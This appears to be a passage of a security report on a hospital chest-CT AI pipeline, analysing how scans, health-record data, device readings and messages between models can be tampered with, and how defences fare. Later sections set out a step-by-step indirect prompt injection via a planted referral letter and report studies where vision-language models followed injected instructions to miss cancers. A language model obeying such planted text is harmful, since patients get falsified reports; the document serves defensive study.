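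| Overall structure | The parser, which is the code that unpacks the file | Crash the parser or take control of its machine |
| Patient's name and number, identifiers for the examination and series | Archive, orchestrator, viewer | Attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient |
| Scan type, body part, series description | The orchestrator's routing and A's selection | Send the scan to the wrong model, or make A choose the wrong series |
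| Pixel spacing and other scaling values | B's measurements | Change a nodule's size without altering the picture |
| Pixels | A, B and the radiologist | Hide a nodule, add one or mislead only the model |

The preamble can hold anything, which lets one file serve as two formats. In 2019, security researchers used this to make a file that was both a valid scan and a Windows program. An attacker would still need a way to start the program. Overwriting the preamble when a file arrives removes the problem with little downside, unless older software in the hospital uses the preamble.

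The parser is a more serious exposure because it processes the file before anyone has assessed the content. Many products share the same parsing code. Yaben and colleagues found 700 servers running versions of DCMTK, a free toolkit, with a 2022 flaw that lets an attacker run code. Another 420 ran the newest version as of January 2026, but a similar flaw in it became public a few months later. Prompt updates would have protected the 700 servers from the 2022 flaw, but they could not have protected the other 420 from the later flaw until a fix was available.

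In the CT pipeline, the orchestrator's parser matters most because an attacker who hijacks the orchestrator gains credentials for every model. The hospital can run the parser in a separate process that has no credentials, reject malformed files, and write a clean copy with only the fields that A and B need. Strict parsing may also reject legitimate files from older scanners if they are slightly irregular, and it does not catch false content in well-formed files.

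An attacker can change a reported measurement by editing the pixel spacing in the header, and the file will still be well-formed. If a nodule is 20 pixels across and the header gives 0.7 millimetres per pixel, B reports 14 millimetres. If the attacker changes the spacing to 0.2, B reports 4 millimetres from the same picture. A plausibility check would catch this, because a CT slice is typically 512 pixels wide and the image would be only 10 centimetres across, too narrow for an adult chest. But with a spacing of 0.55, the nodule would measure 11 millimetres and the image 28 centimetres, which is believable for a small adult.

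An attacker who can store files in the archive can add a false series to a real examination by copying its identifiers, without altering any existing files. Model A receives every series over interface 2 and picks the most suitable, so it could choose a false one that is clean and well labelled. The NIH prostate pipeline described earlier chose its images by matching text rules against labels, and anyone who can write the labels can satisfy such rules. One countermeasure is to have the orchestrator compare the series it receives with the scanner's report of what it produced, which DICOM supports. This works only if the attacker can't also forge the report.

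A swapped identity is harder to detect from the file alone, since both the scan and the name are real. The orchestrator can compare the name, birth date and examination number with the order in the health record. This catches the swap unless the attacker has copied all three from another patient's order. Even then, comparing the scan with the named patient's earlier scans may show that the anatomy is different. Header fields can also hold free text, which an attacker could use to insert instructions if it reaches a language model such as D.

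### Structured data from the health record

The CT pipeline takes only free text from the health record. But C's maker might well add age or smoking history to the risk score, and many clinical models use only structured data. A laboratory result or vital sign in FHIR has a code for the type of measurement, a value, a unit, a time and a reference to the patient. Software can check each field, but any of them can be false in a formally valid record.

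If an attacker changes the unit on a weight of 80 kilograms to pounds, the patient appears to weigh 36 kilograms, and a dosing model could recommend less than half the right dose. If the attacker puts this morning's date on last week's normal potassium result, a model may miss a dangerous change. Changing the patient reference causes a genuine result to be used in the wrong person's treatment.

A receiver that accepts only one unit for each type of measurement will reject a weight in pounds when it expects kilograms, but not a record in which the attacker has changed the number and left the unit alone. Comparing the number with the patient's earlier values is a better test, since few adults lose half their weight in a month. But a sudden change in potassium may be what the model is meant to detect, so a check that rejects every jump would reject readings from the sickest patients. Asking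 for a repeat measurement is safer than discarding the value.

Access controls on these systems are also weaker than they should be. Brüggemann and colleagues found 242 FHIR endpoints that disclosed patient data without a login. These endpoints reported about 2.1 million patient entries, some of which may be test data. The team also found 917 endpoints for HL7 version 2, an older messaging standard that hospitals still use to pass record updates between systems. None of them used the standard's login feature. The team assumes, but didn't test, that an attacker could alter data on almost all of these endpoints. This is plausible because HL7 version 2 is mainly used to push updates.

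### Replacing or editing the image

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues used a generative system called CT-GAN to add lung nodules to CT scans and to remove them. The altered scans could fool both radiologists and commercial detection software. The tools have since become easier to use. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes image editors that add or remove lesions in real scans from written instructions, and presents a collection of such edits covering 19 conditions. An attacker could also replace the whole scan with a synthetic one. *CTForensics* (2026) tests detection of such images from ten generative models.

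The editing also has legitimate uses. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) removes and inserts nodules to find out what drives a cancer-risk model's predictions, and C's maker could test its own model the same way.

The attack requires write access to the image but no knowledge of the models. If the attacker alters the scan between the archive and the orchestrator, the radiologist's viewer still loads the original from the archive and shows the nodule that B missed. If the attacker alters it in the archive or on the scanner, the radiologist and the models all receive the same false picture, and the final human check loses most of its value.

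One defence is to look for traces that the editing software leaves. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on chest CTs altered by one generative model and tested it on scans altered by others. The detector examines small patches of each slice, gives more weight to suspicious ones, and combines the slices into a score for the scan. Its average AUC was 92.0%, against 82.9% for the best earlier method. An AUC of 92% means that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered scan higher than a randomly chosen untouched one 92% of the time. The average for individual pairs of training and test generators ranged from 84.2% to 99.3%.

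That is a large improvement, but it doesn't make the detector ready for routine screening. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that it caught 90% of altered scans and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. A hospital with 10,000 chest CTs a year, one of them altered, would investigate about 500 false alarms for a 90% chance of finding it. The detector might be more useful for examining a scan that someone already doubts. Pontorno and colleagues also note that all their scans came from one public collection, and that they have not yet tested the detector on data from several hospitals or on other parts of the body. Removed nodules may be harder to detect than added ones, at least for some detectors. Pontorno and colleagues report that one earlier method struggled with removals because the filled-in area looks statistically like healthy tissue.

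A digital signature is a better defence where the hospital can get one, because it doesn't depend on finding traces of editing. The scanner signs the pixels and the important header fields when it makes the image, and the orchestrator checks the signature before it calls A. DICOM has supported signatures for years, but they are optional.

Signatures don't cover every case:

- Hospitals legitimately correct names and compress images after a scan, which breaks a signature that covers those parts. If the signature leaves out the name, an attacker can swap patients.
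- Older scanners and other clinics may send unsigned images. The hospital has to accept some of them or turn patients away.
- A compromised scanner can sign a false image, and the signature will be valid.

The last case is realistic. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) examined IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. One compatible camera came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known vulnerabilities. IDx-DR's developers had assessed many security risks in their own product but not in the camera. Malware on that computer could alter each photograph before it could be signed.

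Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier images can still help reveal tampering. If last year's CT shows a 12-millimetre nodule and this year's shows clear lung, someone should ask why. This check isn't available for a first scan, and it fails if the attacker can edit the old images too.

### Small changes aimed at the model

Evasion also changes the pixels, but the attacker aims to mislead the model while keeping the picture looking normal. In the simplest version, the attacker works out whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel a little in that direction. Each change is too small to notice, but the model's output depends on thousands of pixels, so together the changes can make B miss a nodule that is plainly visible to a person.

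The attacker needs the same write access as for editing, plus information about the model. With a copy of the model, they can calculate the changes directly (a white-box attack). Otherwise, they can send the model many trial inputs and observe the outputs (a black-box attack), or develop the changes on a similar model and hope they also work on the target. The altered series must also pass A's selection, and its tiny changes must survive any resizing or filtering before B analyses the images.

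*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists attacks of this kind alongside data breaches and image manipulation as threats to radiology. In the CT pipeline, evasion seems less dangerous than editing the image, because it takes more knowledge and leaves the nodule visible to the radiologist. An attacker who can write to the archive could erase the nodule instead. Evasion would matter more in a system that acts on the model's output before anyone looks at the image. Even in the CT pipeline, a draft report that mentions no nodule could make a hurried radiologist less likely to look for one.

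Checking a signature detects evasion if the attacker alters the image after signing. Another defence is to run B on both the original image and a slightly blurred copy, and to flag the scan if the results differ much. Blurring tends to destroy finely tuned changes, but it can also erase a genuine small nodule, and an attacker who knows about the check can look for changes that survive it.

### False readings from a connected device

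Bedside monitors and wearable sensors also feed data into the pipeline, as the scanner and archive do. These devices often come from a different manufacturer than the model, and the patient may connect them.

Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 machine-learning devices on the FDA's list, across 13 medical specialties, and searched for known weaknesses in the equipment that supplies their data. They found at least one weakness for several of the devices. Attackers could exploit some weaknesses over the internet, while others required them to be nearby, for example to shine infrared light at a camera that measures breathing. Signatures and encryption would not prevent the infrared attack, because the false signal exists before the camera records anything.

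Their experiment concerned a system that predicts blood glucose and suggests insulin doses. The commercial product's model was confidential, so they used a published model, with data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The imagined attacker can alter readings from a continuous glucose monitor as they travel to the phone over Bluetooth. The attacker can also read, but not change, the meals and insulin doses recorded on the phone, which helps keep the false readings consistent with those records. Software searched for false readings that would make the model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low. A patient who trusted that prediction could take a dangerous overdose of insulin.

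| True level | Situation | Wrongly classed as high, lowest to highest patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% to 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% to 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% to 100% |

The team achieved these high success rates by altering readings in a dataset. They relied on earlier research for the Bluetooth step and didn't attack a working product. Every false reading was in the high range, from 125 or 180 up to 499 milligrams per decilitre. A model that predicts high glucose from high readings is working correctly, so the result shows the effect of false input more than a weakness in the model. A more accurate model might not have resisted the attack any better.

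Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, built a tool to find such entry points. It extracts a device's technologies from its documents, searches a public database for their known flaws, and uses a language model to describe how someone could exploit each flaw to feed the device false data. They tried it on five FDA-cleared devices, including IDx-DR and an insulin-dosing app. It flagged 57 flaws as relevant, and manual review confirmed 36 of them (63.2%), of which 14 had no patch yet. In one scenario for IDx-DR, an attacker exploits a flaw in a DICOM viewer to alter the exposure settings in the retinal images, much like an attack on interface 1.

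Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for the attack scenarios, but two other language models judged that accuracy and nobody carried out the attacks. The tool also looks at only the ten most recent flaws for each technology, which is questionable for hospitals, where an old computer beside a camera may have much older flaws.

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) defends the model by putting an anomaly detector in front of it, as *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) had done for the same glucose system. The detector learns what ordinary readings look like and flags those that don't fit. Because patients vary so much, a detector trained on all of them accepts a very wide range of readings as ordinary, including false ones. *ROAST* therefore simulates an attack on each patient and scores its impact at each moment by multiplying the squared difference between the true and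 false readings by a weight for how strongly that measurement is associated with the outcome. It then trains the detector only on the group of patients with lower scores, together with some of their simulated false readings.

They tested this on data for predicting glucose, death in hospital and sepsis. Compared with training on genuine data from all patients, recall (the share of false readings that the detector catches) rose by an average of 16.2% in black-box attacks and 3.93% in white-box attacks. The black-box average covers nine combinations of dataset and detector, but it falls to about 7% without the one that improved by 89.8%. That combination used hospital data in which the attack raised pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats per minute, which a simple upper limit would have caught because the highest genuine rate on record was 130.

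Across all the datasets, attacks and detectors, recall was about 0.71, so roughly three in ten false readings went undetected. One detector's precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell from 0.60 to 0.39 in one white-box test. The simulated attackers didn't know a detector was there, and Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that someone who did know could choose readings to avoid it.

The detector flags readings that look unusual, so it offers little protection against a false reading that looks ordinary. An independent measurement offers more. Before a large insulin dose, the app could prompt for a finger-prick test on a separate meter, which the attacker in the 2024 experiment couldn't alter. This works for an occasional dose but not for a pump that adjusts itself every few minutes, and it fails if malware on the phone can change both readings.

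## How does an error or attack pass from one predictive model to the next?

In the CT pipeline, model B analyses only the series that model A selects, and model C scores only the nodules that B outlines. A mistake at A or B therefore limits what the later models can get right. An attacker can cause such a mistake by altering the scan, or can change the message passed at interface 3 or 4. These messages are easiest to change inside the orchestrator, which carries both.

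### What the models send each other

| What crosses | Where in the CT pipeline | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject decision | Interface 3: A's choice of series | A false rejection ends the analysis. A false acceptance gives B images too poor to show small nodules. |
| Outline | Interface 4: the nodule's border | Every measurement taken from the outline shifts with it |
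| Measurement | Interface 4: diameter or volume | One changed number moves the risk score |
| Score | Interface 4: B's confidence that a spot is a nodule, if B sends it | A small change can push the score across a cut-off |
| Embedding | Between A and B, if their maker chose to link them this way | The result changes, and nothing in the message looks wrong to a person |

An embedding is a long list of numbers that summarises an image for another model to use. Unlike a diameter measurement, these numbers have no unit or plausible range, so the receiver can check little beyond the length of the list and the version of the model that produced it.

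Linking models closely can still improve performance. *Integration of Convolutional Neural Networks for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2019) started from a lung pipeline in which the cancer classifier received simple descriptors of each candidate nodule, such as radius, intensity and location. Adding only a malignancy label from another model didn't significantly improve the result. The best way of combining the models raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by up to 15.9%.

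### Gates that drop cases silently

Suppose model A passes 98% of the scans that show cancer, model B finds 95% of the cancers in those scans, and model C flags 90% of the cancers that B finds. The chain catches 83.8% of cancers (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90). Out of 1,000 patients with cancer, A misses 20, B misses another 49 and C misses another 93.

This multiplication is valid only if each rate was measured on the cases that the previous model passed on. Manufacturers are more likely to test their models separately. If the three rates came from separate tests on the same set of cancers, and the models did as well in the chain as they did alone, the chain could catch between 83% and 90% of the cancers. It would catch 83% if no two models missed the same cancer, and 90% if C missed every cancer that A or B missed. Overlapping failures are therefore mildly helpful here, although they are harmful when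 one model checks another.

A drops the fewest patients in this example, but these errors may be the hardest to notice because a rejected scan produces no outline and no score. If the orchestrator treats the job as finished, a radiologist could mistake the missing result for a clear scan. An attacker who can make A reject a scan it would have accepted doesn't need to attack B or C.

A model can also wrongly pass on a case that the next model has no correct category for. *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model* describes a two-model chain for shoulder ultrasound. The first model separates full-thickness tendon tears from everything else, and the second sorts the remainder into intact tendons and lesser damage. On 239 internal test cases, the first model classed six full-thickness tears as something else. The second model had no category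 for a full-thickness tear, so it could not correct any of them. The developers counted each model's errors separately, which shows a team at which step the chain misclassifies patients.

B may contain its own gate. According to *No Surprises* (2020), most deep-learning nodule detectors work in two stages, and the second typically discards false alarms from the first. The study attacked the second stage with synthetic nodules and small image changes, some designed to hide a nodule and others to create a false finding. Training on these examples improved detection on ordinary scans.

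A model that can decline cases is usually judged by its coverage (the share of cases it accepts) and its accuracy on those cases, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) sets out. Using accuracy alone favours a model that rejects difficult patients. Coverage can mislead too. Suppose model A accepts 98% of 10,000 scans, and 100 of the 10,000 show cancer. If 20 of the 200 rejected scans show cancer, A has rejected a fifth of the cancer cases.

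Published results can hide such losses by leaving missed cases out of the denominator. Peters, Christe and colleagues (2023) scanned a model of a human chest containing artificial nodules of known size (*Will I change nodule management recommendations if I change my CAD system?*). One commercial system put 154 of the 174 solid nodules it detected into the right category, or 88.5%. It missed four others, and users could not add them by hand in the software. Counting those four lowers the figure to 86.5%.

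The main control is a record of dropped cases. The orchestrator can match every scan sent for analysis to its result and put each unexplained gap on a list that a named person clears daily. At 200 rejections a year, that is less than one case a day. The viewer can also label each scan "analysed, no nodule found" or "not analysed". A monthly total would be much less useful, because one targeted patient would barely change it. But the record can't be used to find a nodule that B missed in a scan it did analyse, and an attacker who controls the orchestrator could falsify the list. Checking the list against the archive's list of scans would make falsification harder.

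### A small change to an outline

Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so a small error in an outline becomes a larger one in the volume. For example, a round nodule might be 8 millimetres across in an image with 0.7-millimetre pixels. If B draws the border one pixel too far in on every side, the measured diameter falls to 6.6 millimetres and the measured volume falls by 44%.

The effect on the patient depends on how close the nodule is to a threshold. Lung-RADS, a widely used reporting system for lung screening, sorts findings into categories that guide follow-up. Peters and colleagues found that two commercial systems put 26 of 174 solid nodules (14.9%) into different categories. Of those 26, 24 were 8 millimetres wide, which is a threshold between categories. An attacker can therefore have the most effect with the smallest change by targeting nodules near a threshold.

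Such a change could easily be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between products. Kondrashova, Klimeš and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization*, ran two AI tools on 946 screening CTs. The tools disagreed about the Lung-RADS category of 38% of participants. For correctly detected nodules that both tools found, the two tools' volume measurements were closely correlated, but the median was 35.6 cubic millimetres for one tool and 58.8 for the other. One tool measured between the centres of the outermost voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and the other from their outer edges.

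Studies of ordinary outline errors show mixed effects on the next model:

- In *Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas*, a bone tumour classifier identified 87% of the atypical tumours when it used reference outlines and 78% when it used a model's outlines. The confidence intervals overlap widely. The outlining model also returned five empty outlines.
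- In *Evaluating multi-task network architectures for simultaneous breast lesion segmentation and classification*, the classifiers that relied on predicted outlines did worst among the proposed designs. For one of them, the outlines overlapped the reference by 81.7% on average in correctly classified cases and 76.6% in misclassified ones. Difficult images might explain both the poor outlines and the wrong classifications.
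- *Deep learning models based on CT predict prognosis in patients* found almost no loss. A model of survival in oesophageal cancer scored 0.85 with automatic outlines and 0.86 with manual ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. The study calls the two equivalent, which is too strong, since both intervals run from about 0.7 to 0.95.

Deliberate attacks can change outlines far more. *Adversarial Heart Attack* (2021) made a model outline the heart in a chest X-ray as a heart symbol, and also made structures appear progressively larger or smaller. The attack required full access to the model. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) assumed an attacker who could only submit images and see the returned outline, up to 500 times per image. Accuracy was measured by the Dice score,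 which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. Across 31 nodules, an attack designed for ultrasound lowered the average score from 0.76 to 0.47, while a generic attack with the same number of attempts lowered it by only 0.01. Simple defences such as blurring recovered at most 36% of the loss.

The search in that experiment used the correct outline as a guide, which a real attacker might not have. Dietrich and McShannon also didn't test whether the altered outlines would change a clinical decision. None of these medical studies followed a deliberate attack from an altered outline, through another manufacturer's risk model, to a decision about a patient.

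Typed messages are the basic control at interface 4. Each field has a fixed name, unit, permitted range and definition, and C rejects any message that doesn't conform. The definition of a diameter must state whether it is the longest or the average, because products differ. The message also needs the examination's identifier, the nodule count and the exact software release. *Low-dose CT for lung cancer screening*, a position paper from the Italian College of Thoracic Radiology, warns that measured sizes can vary even between releases of the same software, and recommends using the same release over time.

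Range checks stop a diameter of 400 millimetres or a missing unit, but not the false 4-millimetre figure in the earlier example. Recomputing the diameter from the outline catches a changed number, unless the attacker changes the outline to match. Strict definitions let C's maker refuse measurements from a tool it has never tested, though they don't make two products agree. Refusing those measurements leaves some patients without a score.

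### When a later stage weakens an attack

The clearest measurements of how an attack weakens as it passes through a chain of models come from self-driving cars. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested stop signs altered to escape detection. They filmed the signs from a range of distances, recorded how often each detector recognised them, and fed those rates into a driving simulator. The best attack succeeded against the detector 71% of the time, but none of the attacks made the simulated car pass a stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The attacks were weak at the distances where the car had to start braking, and by then a tracking stage had already registered the sign.

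That protection depended on the attacker ignoring the rest of the system. When the team designed the attack to account for the car's braking and tracking, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in tracking software. The tracker dropped an object only after the detector had missed it for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds of video, so an attack on the detector alone needed a success rate of at least 98%. The team instead shifted the object's detected position slightly, which caused the tracker's error correction to infer a false movement. With three altered frames, this worked nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object.

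The CT pipeline is less able to withstand an attack because B receives only one scan and C one set of outlines, whereas a car receives dozens of images of the same sign. A nodule usually covers several slices, and some patients have earlier scans, so a manufacturer could use these to build in similar repetition. The driving results suggest that the team should test any such safeguard against an attacker who knows how it works.

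### Scores that arrive without their uncertainty

Suppose B measures a nodule at 7.8 millimetres. *HSV-Net*, a recent model for outlining lung nodules, had an average diameter error of 0.72 millimetres in a test on only 12 tumours, and the models it was compared with did worse. With that error, the true diameter could easily be 7.1 or 8.5 millimetres, on either side of the 8-millimetre boundary. If B sends only "7.8", C returns a single score and the radiologist has no warning that the category is in doubt.

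Cut-offs discard uncertainty as well. If B reports only spots that it rates at least 50% likely to be nodules, it leaves out a spot rated 49%, and C receives the same message as for a healthy lung. An attacker who wants to hide a borderline nodule therefore needs to lower B's confidence only slightly.

The control is for B to pass its uncertainty to C. B could send its confidence and a margin of error with each measurement. C could then compute the risk at both ends of the range and flag the case if the two results would lead to different follow-up. *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* (2019) distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little training data, which more data would reduce, from uncertainty that comes from the image itself. In the second case, the model should decline to answer or a later analysis should allow for the error.

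Tracking uncertainty through the chain requires an estimate from every model. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* noted in 2023 that very few models in clinical use provided uncertainty estimates.

Attacks can also make a model confidently wrong. Developers often defend a model by training it on attacked images, but *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this can make its uncertainty estimates worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper proposes a training method that also stabilises the estimates under attack. Even good estimates don't prevent tampering at interface 4, where someone who can change the diameter can also change its margin. Radiologists may also learn to ignore a model's flags if it flags a third of its cases.

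### Models that fail on the same inputs

A hospital might add a second nodule detector to check B. Suppose each detector misses 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get past both, and the second detector catches nothing that the first missed.

When the failures of two checks are partly correlated, the share of attacks that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share each check misses and *r* is the correlation. If *p* is 5% and *r* is 0.5, both checks miss 2.6% of attacks, more than ten times the 0.25% they would both miss if their failures were independent.

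Failures shared by two detectors save an attacker work. Suppose each detector misses 5% of test attacks. An attack that gets past one has a 5% chance of getting past the other if their failures are independent, and is certain to do so if both fail on the same inputs. The 5% is an average over the attacks chosen for the test, but a real attacker can search for inputs that both detectors miss and use only those.

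Models from different companies can share failures because they share a base network, a large model already trained on a broad collection of images. Companies typically adapt such a network to their own task instead of training a model from scratch. To measure the effect, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, took 11 public base networks, left them unchanged and trained small output layers on top to outline structures such as polyps, brain tumours and the optic disc. When they compared Dice scores image by image, the average correlation between models with the same or closely related base networks was 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. For other pairs, it was 0.23 to 0.68.

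They also estimated how many independent models each group was equivalent to. For *M* models whose failures have an average correlation *r*, this effective number is *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1) × *r*). Four models therefore count as four if their failures are uncorrelated, but as one if they always fail together. When a score in roughly the lowest third counted as a failure, groups of four models with different base networks were equivalent to only 1.56 to 2.92 independent models on average.

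Three models that outline abdominal organs on CT were worth only 1.07 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.90. If two checks each missed 5% of errors and were correlated to that degree, 4.5% of errors would get past both. This figure is only an illustration, because failures under attack may overlap more or less than ordinary ones. Two of the three CT models also came from the same system, and the third had helped to produce some of that system's training labels.

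Further training doesn't reliably separate the models. When Choi and colleagues adapted the entire networks to outline the optic cup, the effective number for groups of four models fell from 2.42 to 1.65 or 1.75, depending on the training settings. It barely changed for polyps.

Those experiments concern ordinary errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They used one base network for microscope images of tissue to create a faint noise pattern, then added that same pattern to new images and tested seven base networks, each with a simple classifier on top. Accuracy fell to 12.3% on the network used to make the pattern, close to guessing among nine tissue types. On two networks not used to make it, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.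 The test covered small patches of tissue rather than whole diagnoses, and all seven networks had the same general architecture.

Attacks can also carry over from a public base network to private models built on it. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack developed using only SAM, an openly available model for outlining objects. The paper reports that the attack misled models adapted from SAM without using any information about their tasks or training data. A company that builds on a public model may therefore expose much of what an attacker needs, even if it keeps its own model secret.

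Choosing different base networks helps stop an error or attack from passing between models, but doesn't guarantee it. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that some attacks carried over to models with a different image-processing network. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made models fail the same individuals, while the effect of sharing a base network depended on how developers had adapted it.

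To test whether a cross-check is independent, the hospital can ask each supplier which base network and training collections it used. It can then run both models on the same cases, once with ordinary scans and once with attacked ones, and count how often both fail. A check that works differently may be better than another neural network. For example, a conventional tool could estimate the nodule's size from pixel brightness. It would probably resist noise aimed at neural networks, but it would not detect that someone had erased the nodule from a scan.

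Radiologists are a more independent check than another model, but not a fully independent one. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms also tend to be hard for AI. According to the paper, current reporting standards for clinical AI don't appear to require developers to measure how much radiologists' and AI errors overlap.

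Independent checks also produce more false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine scans and either flag triggers a review, staff will review 9.75% of genuine scans when the false alarms are independent, but only 5% when they coincide. Requiring both detectors to flag a scan would reduce the workload, but an attacker would then have to evade only one of them.

### When a model is missing

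C's cloud service will sometimes fail to respond, with or without an attacker. The orchestrator therefore needs a safe state, which is a fixed behaviour that keeps the patient safe without the missing result. In the CT pipeline, it could keep B's outlines, mark the risk score as unavailable and send the scan to the radiologist's normal reading list. It should never substitute a zero or the score from last year's scan. The same state can handle a rejection by A, a malformed message at interface 4 or a disagreement between two detectors.

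Switching automatically to an older or simpler model gives an attacker another means of attack. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) studied systems that send easy questions to a small language model and hard ones to a large one. It describes how an attacker who controls only the input text could steer questions to the weaker model. In the CT pipeline, someone who can block the connection to C could similarly force every scan onto a weaker fallback model.

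A safe state also needs enough radiologists to take over C's work. They can judge the nodules themselves if C is down for an hour, but if an attacker blocks it for two weeks, reading lists may grow until patients wait longer for a diagnosis. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which scans to read first. The safe state can't help when C returns a plausible but wrong score, because such a score doesn't trigger the orchestrator to enter it.

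## What changes when one of the models is a language model or an agent?

Models A, B and C take images and numbers as input, so an attacker has to change an image or a number to mislead them. Model D takes text as input, and it may treat any of that text as an instruction. Someone who can add a paragraph to a patient's record may therefore be able to change the draft report without altering the scan, the other models or the network.

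### Why a language model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A program can send a database a query in one field and a patient's name in another, and the database won't run the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent barrier. D receives its standing instructions and all its other input as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and it writes the report by repeatedly predicting the next token from the whole sequence.

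Markers in the sequence show where the instructions end and the notes begin, and training makes the model more likely to follow text in some positions than in others. But a well-worded sentence in the notes can override this learned tendency.

Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection. It is direct if the attacker writes to the model, and indirect if the attacker hides the instruction in material that the model reads. The hiding place can be almost anything that reaches the model, including invisible characters, file metadata and images, as Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out. In the CT pipeline, D's attack surface could include:

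- earlier notes, referral letters and messages from the patient
- text fields in C's output, and image labels if the orchestrator passes them on
- guidelines or reference cases that D looks up, which someone may have poisoned
- words inside a scanned letter or a CT slice, if D can read images

A doctor who opens the same document won't see white text on a white page, but software that extracts the text will pass it to D like any other sentence.

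### How an old letter can change a new report

Suppose an attacker has a stolen account at an outside clinic that refers patients to the hospital.

1. The attacker adds a few sentences to a referral letter, worded as a clinical note. They claim that a specialist has already reviewed the patient's nodule and that later reports should describe it as stable and low-risk.
2. The hospital files the letter in the health record. The letter contains no malicious code, so a virus scanner finds nothing.
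3. Months later, the patient has a chest CT. A selects the right series, B measures a 14-millimetre nodule, and C returns a high risk score.
4. D receives the score over interface 5 and the earlier notes, including the letter, over interface 6.
5. D drafts the report. It might omit the score or change it. It might also state the score correctly and then call the nodule stable, with no need for follow-up, which is harder to notice.
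6. The draft reaches the radiologist's viewer over interface 7. If the radiologist signs it, D will read it at the next scan as one of the hospital's own reports.

Signatures and encryption don't prevent this attack, because C's score reached D unaltered and the letter came from a real clinic. However, the orchestrator still has the correct score, so software could check the draft against it.

The sentences don't need to contain an instruction. A false statement that the nodule is an old scar could have the same effect. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a Mount Sinai study that ran more than a million prompts on nine language models and found that they could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* covers what appears to be the same study and reports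 that the models accepted false information in 32% of the original prompts. In one example, a discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag the advice as unsafe.

A defence that perfectly separated instructions from data would not solve this problem, because D is supposed to use the facts in the notes.

### Tests on medical tasks

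Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy images, skin photographs and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each image, and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it, sometimes in faint or tiny lettering. They made 594 attacks in total.

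Zhang, Qadir and colleagues reported a similar test in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (July 2026). It used 100 video clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a piece of gauze. The table gives the share of cancers missed in the first study and the share of wrong answers in the second, where the injected text was in the prompt.

| Test | Model | Errors without injection | Errors with injection |
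|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer images | Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Cancer images | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Cancer images | GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Cancer images | Reka Core | 41% | 92% |
| Surgical video | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 74% |
| Surgical video | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 55% |
| Surgical video | o4-mini-high | 35% | 79% |
| Surgical video | Qwen 2.5-VL | 30% | 79% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor but still gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. In a smaller test with false text displayed throughout clips of bleeding, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

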